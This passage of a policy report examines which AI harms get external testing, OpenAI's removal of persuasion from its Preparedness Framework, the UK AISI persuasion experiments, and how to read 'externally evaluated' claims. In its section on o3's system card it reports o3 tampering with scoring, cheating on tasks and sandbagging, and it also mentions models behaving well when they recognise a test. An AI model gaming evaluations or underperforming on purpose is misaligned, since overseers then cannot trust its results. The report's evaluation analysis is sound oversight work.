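- 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation properly.

A report could also earn a point for environmental and financial costs by giving technical details, such as the hardware used, that would let a reader estimate the cost. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring. On 390 items that two people scored separately, their scores were identical 85% of the time.

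Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The table below shows where developers reported nothing and how many outside assessments the researchers found. Each outside assessment is one source's evaluation of one model in one category, so a leaderboard that ranks 50 models counts as 50 assessments.

| Category | Release reports with nothing on it | Outside assessments |
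|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Labour of data workers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

The gap between the two averages probably exaggerates the difference in thoroughness. A developer's report scored 0 for every category it skipped, but it seems an outside source was scored only on the categories it evaluated. The percentages in the table are easier to interpret, although a developer that reported nothing may still have run tests internally.

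Among the largest American developers, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. xAI scored 0 in every category. Reporting also declined over time at several companies. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its early models, including the first two Llama releases, but only vaguely for its most recent model in the sample. Reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Bias scores recovered in the last quarter studied, but only 11 models came out that quarter, too few to establish a new trend.

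To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people who had worked on evaluations, five of them at companies. One company employee called bias "not a priority right now" and said the company downplayed it because of the political climate. This employee also said that evaluations often ran only if they helped sell the product, affected business metrics or were required by regulation. Another company employee said the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing rather than look bad. Other interviewees blamed a shortage of staff and of meaningful tests. Interviewees suggested that sensitive content got more attention because it is easier to define and because offensive output damages a company's reputation.

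Ten people recruited through the researchers' own contacts cannot represent the whole industry, but their answers suggest that the severity threshold only partly explains why developers leave societal and present-day harms out of external testing. A company that ignores bias for political reasons would probably still ignore it if its framework had a lower threshold.

The researchers recorded whether each evaluation came from the developer or an outsider, but not whether the developer had asked for the outside ones. Much of the outside work came from academic papers and public leaderboards, so developers probably didn't commission most of it. Although the study is good evidence that outsiders examine these harms, it is therefore weak evidence of how often developers ask them to.

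*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. It covers far more models than the first study but is not an independent check on it. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, which test models on multi-step tasks, but for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This fits the earlier finding that outsiders do most of the published work on social harms. Outsiders' scores still need checking, because when several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

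### Who examined each harm

Outsiders test for bias mainly on their own initiative, for example by asking a model the same question about different groups of people and comparing the answers. Google's testers examined "societal risk" in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have included bias, but no finding about bias is public. When results come only after release, people use the model without them. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after the model came out, when many people were already using it.

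Privacy is harder to test from outside. Evaluators can try to make a model repeat personal information from its training data, but without access to that data they may struggle to tell whether the model has leaked the information or made it up. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, summarises a 2024 workshop at which Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, described attacks of this kind. He called his process ad hoc, and said it was unclear whom to notify when a flaw affected every product built on a model. He was describing work that no developer had commissioned. A developer could commission the same attacks before release and give the testers enough training data to confirm what they find.

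Outsiders have estimated the environmental impact of many models without being asked, but their estimates depend on information that developers control. These estimates require knowing how much computing power the developer used and where, because emissions from the same amount of electricity can vary widely by location. One interviewee complained that some computing providers would not even disclose a data centre's postcode. The developer would have to let an auditor check its energy records, because testing the finished model wouldn't provide this information.

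**Labour** is the only category for which the researchers counted no outside assessments. Companies often pay contractors to label training data and review disturbing material, and this work can be badly paid and psychologically harmful. Evaluators can't tell from a model's answers how its developer treated these workers. But an auditor with access to contracts and staff could apply existing standards for fair digital work, such as the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute.

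**Sexual imagery** gets some government attention, as Britain's institute has a team studying the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Brundage and colleagues include these images and intimate images made without consent in their proposed scope for audits. But none of the commissioned tests recorded earlier for eleven models is described as a test of sexual imagery. Outsiders also face an unusual obstacle because making an image of child abuse is a serious crime, even when done to test a filter. Speakers at the 2024 workshop called for more legal protection for outside evaluators. Until they have it, a developer would need to arrange such tests with a body legally authorized to run them.

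Outsiders have examined harm to **users' mental health** at a developer's request, on their own initiative and as advisers. Microsoft's work on GPT-5 was a commissioned test. In August 2026, Transluce published a much larger evaluation, in which it simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. This evaluation falls between commissioned and uncommissioned work. Transluce ran it independently, but OpenAI and Anthropic shared anonymised information about how real users seek support, and both companies and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled when a user approached suicide through fiction or roleplay.

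Other groups have tested finished products. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported that some protections OpenAI had promised did not work as described.

### Advice in place of testing

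OpenAI also consults clinicians through its Global Physician Network and its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Its post on external testing describes both groups as advisers on its mental health work, separate from its third-party assessments. A reader could still conclude that mental health had received the same outside scrutiny as biology.

A psychiatrist can advise a developer on what a chatbot should say to someone who is suicidal without knowing what it actually says three hours into a conversation, which testing can show. Such advice can improve a product, and may prevent harm that a test would only have measured. But advice alone produces no failure rate that outsiders can compare between models, so a developer can follow it badly without anyone noticing.

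Some clinicians have gone further and helped OpenAI build a test. More than 80 licensed experts contributed to the benchmark described in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* explains how it works:

1. OpenAI created 1,215 synthetic conversations involving adults, teenagers, carers and clinicians. Just over half were not urgent, and 28% were emergencies.
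2. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria for a good response, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion was worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance.
3. OpenAI generated four responses from each model and had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its own models, grade them against the criteria.

The clinicians' work makes the questions more credible, and the everyday conversations fill a gap left by tests that cover only emergencies. But OpenAI designed the benchmark, chose the grader and published the scores. As Diario TI points out, this isn't independent clinical validation. Sol might also miss faults that it shares with other OpenAI models. The benchmark is open, so an outside organisation could rerun it with a different grader.

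Under the rules for the coverage table, MentalHealthBench gets the label "built test". Advisory councils don't belong in any cell because they have not tested anything. A developer that wants to acknowledge them can name them in a note below the table.

### The case for a narrow list

Developers have good reasons to prioritize catastrophic risks. A company can correct a biased model after complaints, but it can't undo an attack that kills thousands of people. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone kill ten million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, which may justify extensive testing even though the attack will almost certainly never happen. Independent oversight in other industries often began only after a major disaster, as Brundage and colleagues note, but waiting that long would be too late for the worst risks of AI.

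Evaluators are also scarce, and they have little time before a release. Even when different experts examine different harms, they all need secure access and help from the same staff at the developer. Every extra assignment could leave less time for testing biological and cyberattack risks, which evaluators already complain is too short.

Some harms are also easier to measure after release or in a particular use. Bias, for example, can depend on the task, and a model that treats people fairly when summarising their medical notes may treat them unfairly when ranking their job applications. Researchers tested ChatGPT Health, a feature that lets users link their medical records, on 60 cases written by clinicians. They varied details such as the patient's gender, producing 960 responses. According to dpa-AFX's *Independent Review Raises Safety Concerns Over ChatGPT Health Feature*, ChatGPT Health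 told patients to stay at home or book a routine appointment in over half of the situations that needed immediate hospital care. It was also more likely to play down symptoms if the case included a friend's reassurance. A general test of the underlying model could easily have missed these problems. OpenAI replied that the study might not reflect real use, which is a reasonable caution about invented cases but also a reason to test more realistic ones.

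Existing laws cover many present-day harms. Regulators enforce rules on privacy, discrimination and employment, and people who have been harmed can sue. No comparable body of law has dealt with a model that helps someone design a virus, so voluntary testing may add more for that risk.

Finally, any list of risks has to leave some out. Brundage and colleagues' proposal is broader than most frameworks, but it concentrates on harms directly linked to a company's action or failure to act. It leaves out structural risks, such as the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI, although the researchers do not oppose auditing for them. An evaluator would struggle to determine how much one model had contributed to an economy-wide change.

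These arguments are better reasons for ranking harms by priority than for leaving any out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) distinguishes social harms that accumulate over time from catastrophic risks, and recommends continuing to assess both. Brundage and colleagues offer some evidence that a broader list need not be endless. They checked their four risk categories, including emergent social phenomena, against 300 recent incidents. The categories covered all the incidents except those that involved other kinds of AI or did not cause very significant harm.

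### The critics' case

Critics reply that present harms are certain, while the probability of a catastrophe is a guess. If the true chance in the example above were one in ten million, the expected toll would fall from 1,000 deaths to one, and nobody can measure the probability well enough to choose between those figures. The people harmed by today's products can be identified, and some have lawyers.

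Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test their models as though every user were a typical adult. Both have taken part in OpenAI's external red-teaming network, so they know some of this testing from the inside. They identify five characteristics that affect how badly a system's behaviour can hurt someone:

- how well the person understands what the system is and whose interests it serves;
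- how easily they can stop using it;
- whether they are still learning a skill that they hand over to it;
- how much damage they can do by acting on a mistake;
- how likely the system is to replace their human relationships.

The same wrong answer could harm a ten-year-old and a finance director very differently. Four of the five characteristics are elevated in people over 65, more than in any other age group, but Williams and Scurrell found no tests designed for them. Most existing protections apply only to children.

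They also think the testing process pushes slow harms aside. A company about to launch a product designs its tests to confirm that the product is ready. Harms that take months to appear and are hard to trace to a single cause are the easiest to leave for later testing. The researchers also point out that reported AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025. That count includes many kinds of harm and would probably rise with growing use and press attention even if the systems were no more dangerous. They have not yet tested their proposed framework, and they acknowledge that evidence is missing for part of it, such as whether AI stops young professionals from learning to do their jobs.

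Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained more broadly at the 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Her criticism also applies to the choice of which risks to test. A developer that defines safety as the absence of catastrophe can report success in any year without one, and it never has to publish an outsider's findings about the harms its customers already complain of. The company benefits from this choice even if its staff sincerely believe that biological weapons matter most.

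Testing before release may not be the best way to prevent a harm, even when the harm is as certain as the critics say. Training a model certainly damages the environment, for example, but most of that damage has already happened by the time a tester receives the model.

### Both arguments applied to vulnerable users of chatbots

Harm to vulnerable chatbot users is a useful test of both arguments because it can be fatal, it is happening now, and evaluators have shown they can partly measure it. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation published in October 2026. The newspaper linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long conversations with ChatGPT the previous year, and counted at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. The link doesn't establish that the chatbot caused any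 of these deaths, because many people in distress use ChatGPT and some would have come to harm without it.

These cases fall well below OpenAI's severity threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. But ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so a flaw that seriously injured one in 100,000 of them would injure more than 9,000 people. Whether the harm counts as severe therefore depends partly on whether the developer adds up separate cases or looks for one large event. A user's death is also irreversible, even if the developer can fix the model before anyone else is harmed.

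A shortage of outside experts is a weak reason for leaving these harms out of external testing. OpenAI consulted 170 mental-health professionals in 2025 and more than 80 in 2026, and Transluce has shown that a small nonprofit can run a large evaluation. Clinicians could help with this work without taking virologists and security researchers away from other tests, although both groups would still compete for the developer's time before a launch.

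The argument for measuring the harm after release is stronger. Emotional dependence can take months to develop, and Williams and Scurrell themselves say that static tests before release can't detect it. OpenAI also improved its models in response to evidence from use. It retired GPT-4o and says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. It also reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London separately found that GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o.

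But these corrections came after people had died, and a 99% success rate still means an average of one failure per 100-response conversation. Evaluators can find some of these problems before release by simulating conversations to see whether a model encourages a delusion or fails to direct someone in crisis to human help. A new version of an established chatbot is especially easy to test this way because the developer knows how people used the last one.

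Existing law helps less than defenders of these omissions suggest. Lawsuits can compensate families and give companies a reason to be careful, but a court may take years to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a death, and by then the company will have replaced the model several times. Courts also don't test new versions before release.

The defence justifies giving biological weapons more of the available time and secrecy, but not leaving vulnerable users out of external testing before release. A developer with a mass-market chatbot should give this harm its own row and commission an outside test of it for each major release. The testers should include clinicians and should use the consumer app, since it can behave differently from the version most evaluators get. They should also hold long conversations and simulate teenagers and older people as well as typical adults. Testing for dependence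 would need a second assignment, in which outsiders follow consenting users for several months after launch.

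## Keeping coverage when a framework drops or reclassifies a risk

OpenAI's list of tracked risks included persuasion until April 2025, but never included bias or emotional dependence. When a developer drops a risk from its list, it may also stop testing for it. If it does, readers can't tell whether newer models are more dangerous in that respect than older ones.

### What each status triggers

Under OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, the work required before a release depends on where the company has put a risk:

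- **Tracked Category.** OpenAI tests every model the framework covers and, for major releases, promises to publish capability results for each category.
- **Research Category.** OpenAI promises public summaries of its research "where feasible", but it doesn't have to test each new model.
- **Usage policy.** OpenAI forbids certain uses and investigates customers who break the rules. This work mostly happens after release, so its results usually appear in reports on misuse instead of the system card.

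A framework's requirements are minimums, and a developer can do more. The system card for o3 reports two of OpenAI's own tests for bias, which is neither a Tracked nor a Research Category. OpenAI could have kept a persuasion test in the same part of the card.

A framework can also reduce coverage by exempting some models, even if it drops no risk category. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticising the 2025 version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). Under the framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. Anyone comparing two versions of a framework should therefore check which models each covers, as well as which risks.

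### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI promised in the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, to build and keep improving tests for several tracked risks. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among these risks and said that a revised framework was coming. Version 2 followed two months later. The table shows each old category's new status and the tests reported for o3, the first model released under version 2.

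| Category in version 1 | Status in version 2 | OpenAI's tests of o3 | Outside tests of o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Hacking challenges and simulated networks | Pattern Labs, CAISI, UK AISI |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological moved to research | Biology only | CAISI (biology), UK AISI (biology and chemistry) |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication moved to research | Coding and AI research tasks | METR, UK AISI |
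| Persuasion | Removed | None | None |

OpenAI gave a different reason for each change. It separated self-improvement from the rest of autonomy because rapid acceleration in AI research is a distinct danger that needs its own tests. It said its account of how long-range autonomy and autonomous replication could cause harm was not yet mature enough. It moved nuclear weapons because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

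Persuasion did not become a Research Category either. OpenAI said the risk did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, but it did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. In the announcement, OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. In the framework, OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. None of this commits the company to measuring a new model's persuasiveness before release.

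In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz said he was "definitely not okay" with the removal of persuasion, partly because he thought similar frameworks at other companies didn't cover it either. He agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He also quoted the old Critical threshold for persuasion, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could clearly cause severe harm. No model was close to that threshold in 2025, but OpenAI keeps Critical thresholds for other abilities its models also lacked then.

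### System cards before and after the change

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in 2024 under version 1 of the company's Preparedness Framework, rated the model "borderline medium" risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three categories. OpenAI had tested persuasion in both text and audio. A model's overall rating matched its highest-risk category, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

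The April 2025 system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini contains no persuasion test by OpenAI or anyone else. The closest thing is a check on whether the models refuse to produce extremist propaganda. o4-mini correctly refused 28 of 30 such requests. The check measures a safeguard against one kind of content, so a model could pass it and still be extremely good at changing people's minds.

External tests of autonomy continued and began earlier. METR and Apollo evaluated GPT-4o only after its release, according to a LessWrong discussion of the card, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*. Both started testing o3 before its release. METR spent 15 days on o3 and o4-mini and estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half. It also found that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of attempts. On one task, which asked the model to speed up a piece of code, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5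 of 24 attempts.

Apollo tested o3 for sandbagging, one of the new Research Categories, though the framework did not require an outside test. Apollo found that o3 sometimes underperformed on purpose even without a goal in its instructions.

OpenAI moved its own work on autonomy to the self-improvement category. For example, it tested whether o3 could reproduce code changes its engineers had made, and o3 succeeded 44% of the time. That is useful evidence about automated research, but the card reports no separate test by OpenAI of whether o3 could copy itself, acquire resources and resist being shut down, which is how the framework describes autonomous replication.

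### Which losses the change caused

OpenAI very probably stopped publishing its persuasion test because of the new framework. The test appeared under version 1 but not in the first system card under version 2, while tests continued in the categories that were still tracked. OpenAI had also said it was moving persuasion out of the framework.

The absence of an external persuasion test is harder to attribute to the framework. METR's and Apollo's evaluations of GPT-4o covered autonomy and scheming, so there may never have been an external persuasion test. But when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it did remove one way of getting such a test later, because its promise about third-party capability testing applies only to Tracked Categories.

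Some comparisons would have become harder even if persuasion had stayed on the list. Version 2 abolished the "low" and "medium" ratings for every category because, OpenAI said, they had played no practical role in its work. A later model that matched GPT-4o's persuasion result would not have received a "medium" rating to compare with GPT-4o's. Readers could still have compared the underlying scores if OpenAI had kept publishing them.

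METR tested o3 and GPT-5 for autonomy under version 2 of the framework but did not directly test GPT-5.5 in 2026. The framework's categories had not changed in between, so OpenAI's and METR's choices about GPT-5.5 explain the gap better than the reclassification does.

### Other frameworks since then

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Its external testers had examined "societal risk" in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in a later model they examined manipulation by name. Adding the category may have led to the more specific tests, but the European code of practice also lists manipulation, so Google might have commissioned the work anyway.

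Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. By version 3.4 in July, the policy had no thresholds for cyberattack or for nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic was still tracking both risks under its separate compliance framework.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in its May 2026 compliance document, but not in its Preparedness Framework. In August it announced a rewrite of that framework, saying its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cyberattack on 1 September, it still linked to the announcement of the framework's April 2025 version.

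That version appears to have remained the latest through November. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which is organised by stage of development (research, internal use and public release). It may help readers understand OpenAI's safeguards, but it is not a new list of risks.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds for the whole industry. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI favours basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. A developer could use a general measure like this to decide when to test a model more thoroughly, but not which risks to test, so OpenAI will still need a list of domains if it adopts perplexity in the new framework.

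### The UK institute's study of persuasion

Outsiders kept measuring persuasion after OpenAI stopped tracking it. UK AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes three experiments in which the institute and several universities tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. In June 2026, researchers from the institute and Oxford compared AI with expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data.

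The first three experiments worked in much the same way:

1. Participants recruited online rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Software randomly paired each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human.
3. The pair exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes.
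4. The participant rated the same position again.

The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information.

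In the first two experiments, AI moved people's opinions by an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how much less others moved opinions than AI did.

| Persuader | Shortfall compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 6.0 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 4.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |

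The debaters' coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. After it, they matched only the restricted AI, which suggests that the AI's advantage over them came from writing more and faster. The debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about a minute and a half to reply, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. It also made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

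In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers in text, so the results may not apply to people who would avoid such a conversation, or to persuasion by a friend.

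In a coverage table, this study counts as an uncommissioned capability evaluation funded by UK AISI. The models had instructions to persuade, so it does not measure how often they manipulate people unprompted. It also does not cover safeguards against manipulative use.

The study gives mixed support to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. Persuasion clearly meets the test of being measurable. It may also be "net new", since nobody in 2021 could offer millions of people a private conversation with a persuader better than a championship debater. But opinions mostly drifted back within a year, so the study is weak evidence of severe, irremediable harm. An effect of 14 points is also far from convincing almost anyone of anything. OpenAI had reasonable grounds for not giving persuasion the same status as biological weapons, but its measurability and AI's large advantage over experts were good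 reasons to keep it as a Research Category.

### Reasons for dropping a category

A developer may drop a category because its tests are poor. A bad test can mislead readers, and continuing it just to preserve a series of numbers would waste effort. But this is a reason to replace the test, or to move the risk to a Research Category as OpenAI did with autonomous replication, rather than to drop the category.

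The developer may also think a framework is the wrong tool for a risk, as OpenAI does for influence operations, which it tries to catch after release. But OpenAI can't tell from the number of operations its investigators stopped whether its newest model is more persuasive than the last one, because an increase could come from more attempts, better detection or a more capable model. A persuasion test would help distinguish these explanations.

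Limited staff and money are a more practical problem. OpenAI says that frequent releases require tests it can run automatically. Experiments with human participants are slow and expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour and took seven months to run the four experiments. A developer could not repeat that for every model, but it could do so occasionally and use a cheaper test in between.

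Dropping a test altogether leaves a gap in the results that grows over time. Someone who wants to know how persuasion changed between GPT-4o and the models of late 2026 needs results from the models in between, but OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and marks o3 as no longer in production. OpenAI could retest these models if it kept copies, but outsiders may be unable to. The UK study helps a little because it included both ChatGPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4. However, its method differed from OpenAI's, so its results cannot simply be added to OpenAI's earlier ones.

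### How to keep coverage through a change

A developer can narrow its framework without losing track of a risk if it takes three steps when it makes the change.

1. **Announce the change where readers look for results.** OpenAI explained the removal of persuasion in a public post and in the framework's change log. Sixteen months later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed "harmful persuasion" among the framework's risks. The o3 card named the three Tracked Categories but did not mention that persuasion had gone. The first system card after a change should state which risk has moved, why, and which criterion it no longer meets. The coverage table should keep the old row, even if its cells are empty.

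2. **Name who now tests the risk.** A promise to handle a risk elsewhere should identify the team or outside organisation responsible, the question it will answer and when it will next publish a result. For nuclear weapons, a government body with classified access is the natural choice. For persuasion, a developer could ask UK AISI or a university group. It should not simply rely on research that it did not arrange, because those researchers choose their own models and dates and may move on to another subject. If nobody has agreed to take over, the developer should write "none".

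3. **Keep one repeated test.** The developer should choose it before dropping the category and use the same questions, settings and scoring each time. If the test needs replacing, running the old and new versions on the same model would connect the two sets of results. For persuasion, the developer could run a human experiment once a year and an automated count of factual claims for each major release. In the UK study, the number of claims accounted for about 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. That makes it a promising cheap indicator, but it could miss a model that persuades through flattery or a long relationship, so the yearly experiment would still be necessary. The developer should also keep a copy of at least one older model and include it each year, so that a change in the participants or the political climate does not look like a change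 in the models.

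## Writing and checking an "externally evaluated" claim

Most people never see a coverage table and read only a sentence based on it. According to NPR, the companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. That phrase doesn't specify how many risk domains the evaluator will examine. If one of these companies later describes a model as "externally evaluated", its customers could reasonably think that outsiders had examined every important risk.

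### What the claim can mean

There are at least four ways to read the claim, and they need very different evidence.

| Reading | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Outsiders tested at least one domain | The evaluator, the domain, the question it answered, the model version and the dates |
| Outsiders tested the most dangerous domains | The same details for each domain, and a ranking of domains by danger that the developer wrote before it chose evaluators |
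| Outsiders tested every tracked category | An entry for each category in the framework version that applied at release |
| Outsiders judged the model safe as a whole | An outside opinion that covers every serious domain and all three questions, against a stated standard of acceptable risk |

Most large developers can show that outsiders tested at least one domain, but that doesn't mean the model did well. In an external evaluation, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biological prompts. OpenAI could truthfully call Sol "externally evaluated" based on that poor result. Even a good result may not apply far beyond the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings evaluators tested.

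A developer that claims outsiders tested the most dangerous domains has to say which domains those are. Frameworks list severe risks but don't usually rank them. For GPT-5, eight of the eleven outside assignments concerned biology or cyberattack. That supports the claim if biology and cyberattack were the most dangerous domains, but someone more worried about loss of control would disagree that they were.

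The claim about tracked categories is easier to check because the developer has published the list, but the developer also controls it. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, the claim that outsiders had tested every tracked category became easier to make, although nobody had tested anything new. The claim should therefore name the version of the framework.

None of the evaluations described so far supports the claim that outsiders judged a whole model safe. Britain's institute has said that it does not aim to declare any system safe. Financial auditors, by contrast, give an overall judgement. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an American auditing standard, a clean opinion means the auditor has concluded that a company's accounts, "taken as a whole", are presented fairly.

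Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers think current audits reach the lowest level at best and that the top two are not yet feasible. A developer therefore cannot yet get a high-confidence overall judgement.

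An overall judgement would also have to cover what happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A developer's model has eight risk domains, each with a 2% chance of containing a serious hazard that nobody has found, so the expected number of undiscovered hazards is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16. Outsiders test three of the domains. Each test catches 70% of hazards and never raises a false alarm, and all three results are clean.

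A clean result makes a hazard less likely without ruling it out. Out of 1,000 domains with a 2% chance each, 20 would contain a hazard. The tests would catch 14 of these and miss 6, and the 6 would be hidden among 986 clean results. The chance of a hazard in a domain with a clean result is therefore 6 in 986, or about 0.61%. If *p* is the chance before the test and *s* is the share of hazards the test catches, the chance after a clean result is:

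*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

The expected number of hazards left is the sum of this figure over the tested domains, plus the sum of the original *p* over the untested ones. Here the three tested domains contribute about 0.018 and the five untested ones contribute 0.1, for a total of about 0.118. The tests have cut the expected number of hazards by 26%, whereas clean tests of all eight domains would have cut it by 70%.

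So far every domain has been equally risky. In the table, the risk varies between domains but the total stays at 0.16.

| Domains tested | Chance of a hazard in each tested domain | Chance in each untested domain | Expected hazards left | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of average risk | 2% | 2% | 0.118 | 26% |
| Three that the developer already believes safe | 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.150 | 7% |
| The three riskiest | 4% | 0.8% | 0.077 | 52% |
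| All eight | 2% | None untested | 0.049 | 70% |

Testing cuts the expected number by roughly the share of hazards that the tests catch, multiplied by the share of total risk in the tested domains. The tests catch 70% of hazards and the three riskiest domains hold 75% of the risk, so testing those three gives a cut of about 52%. The three safe domains hold only 9% of the risk, so testing them gives a cut of about 6%. Testing one of the riskiest domains would cut the expected number by 17%, more than twice as much as testing all three safe ones.

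The claim "Outsiders tested three of eight domains and found nothing serious" would be true in each of the first three rows. A reader who doesn't know why the developer picked those domains can't tell whether the tests removed 7% of the risk or 52%, so the reason for the selection matters as much as the number of domains tested. An honest developer could end up near 7% by assigning evaluators to the domains where it has the best tests and the strongest safeguards, which may be where the least risk remains.

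The quality of the tests matters too. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave well, so the tests might catch only 30% of hazards. Testing all eight equally risky domains would then cut the expected number of hazards by about 30%, which is barely better than testing three of them well.

The example is simplified. It counts every hazard equally, though a hidden biological hazard could be far worse than a hidden tendency to flatter users. It also treats the domains as independent, though good evidence that a model doesn't deceive its evaluators would make its results in other domains more credible. And no developer knows these probabilities nearly this precisely. A developer can still rank its domains roughly and say whether it had external evaluators examine the highest-ranked ones.

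### How auditors report a limited scope

Auditors of company accounts face a similar problem, called a scope limitation, when they can't check everything they need to. For example, a client might stop them from counting its stock or asking customers how much they owe. *AS 3105* (2017), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed American companies, gives the auditor two main options. The auditor can issue a **qualified opinion**, stating that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of a particular matter, or a **disclaimer**, declining to give an opinion. The choice depends on how important the missing work was, but if the client imposed a significant restriction, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim.

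The international rules set out what to do when management imposes a limit after the auditor has accepted the job. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Ask management to remove the limit.
2. If management refuses, tell the people who oversee the company, usually its board, and look for other ways to get the evidence.
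3. If the evidence is still missing, judge how much damage an undetected error could do.
4. Give a qualified opinion if the possible damage is material but contained. If it could affect the accounts widely, withdraw from the audit or, if that isn't possible, disclaim.

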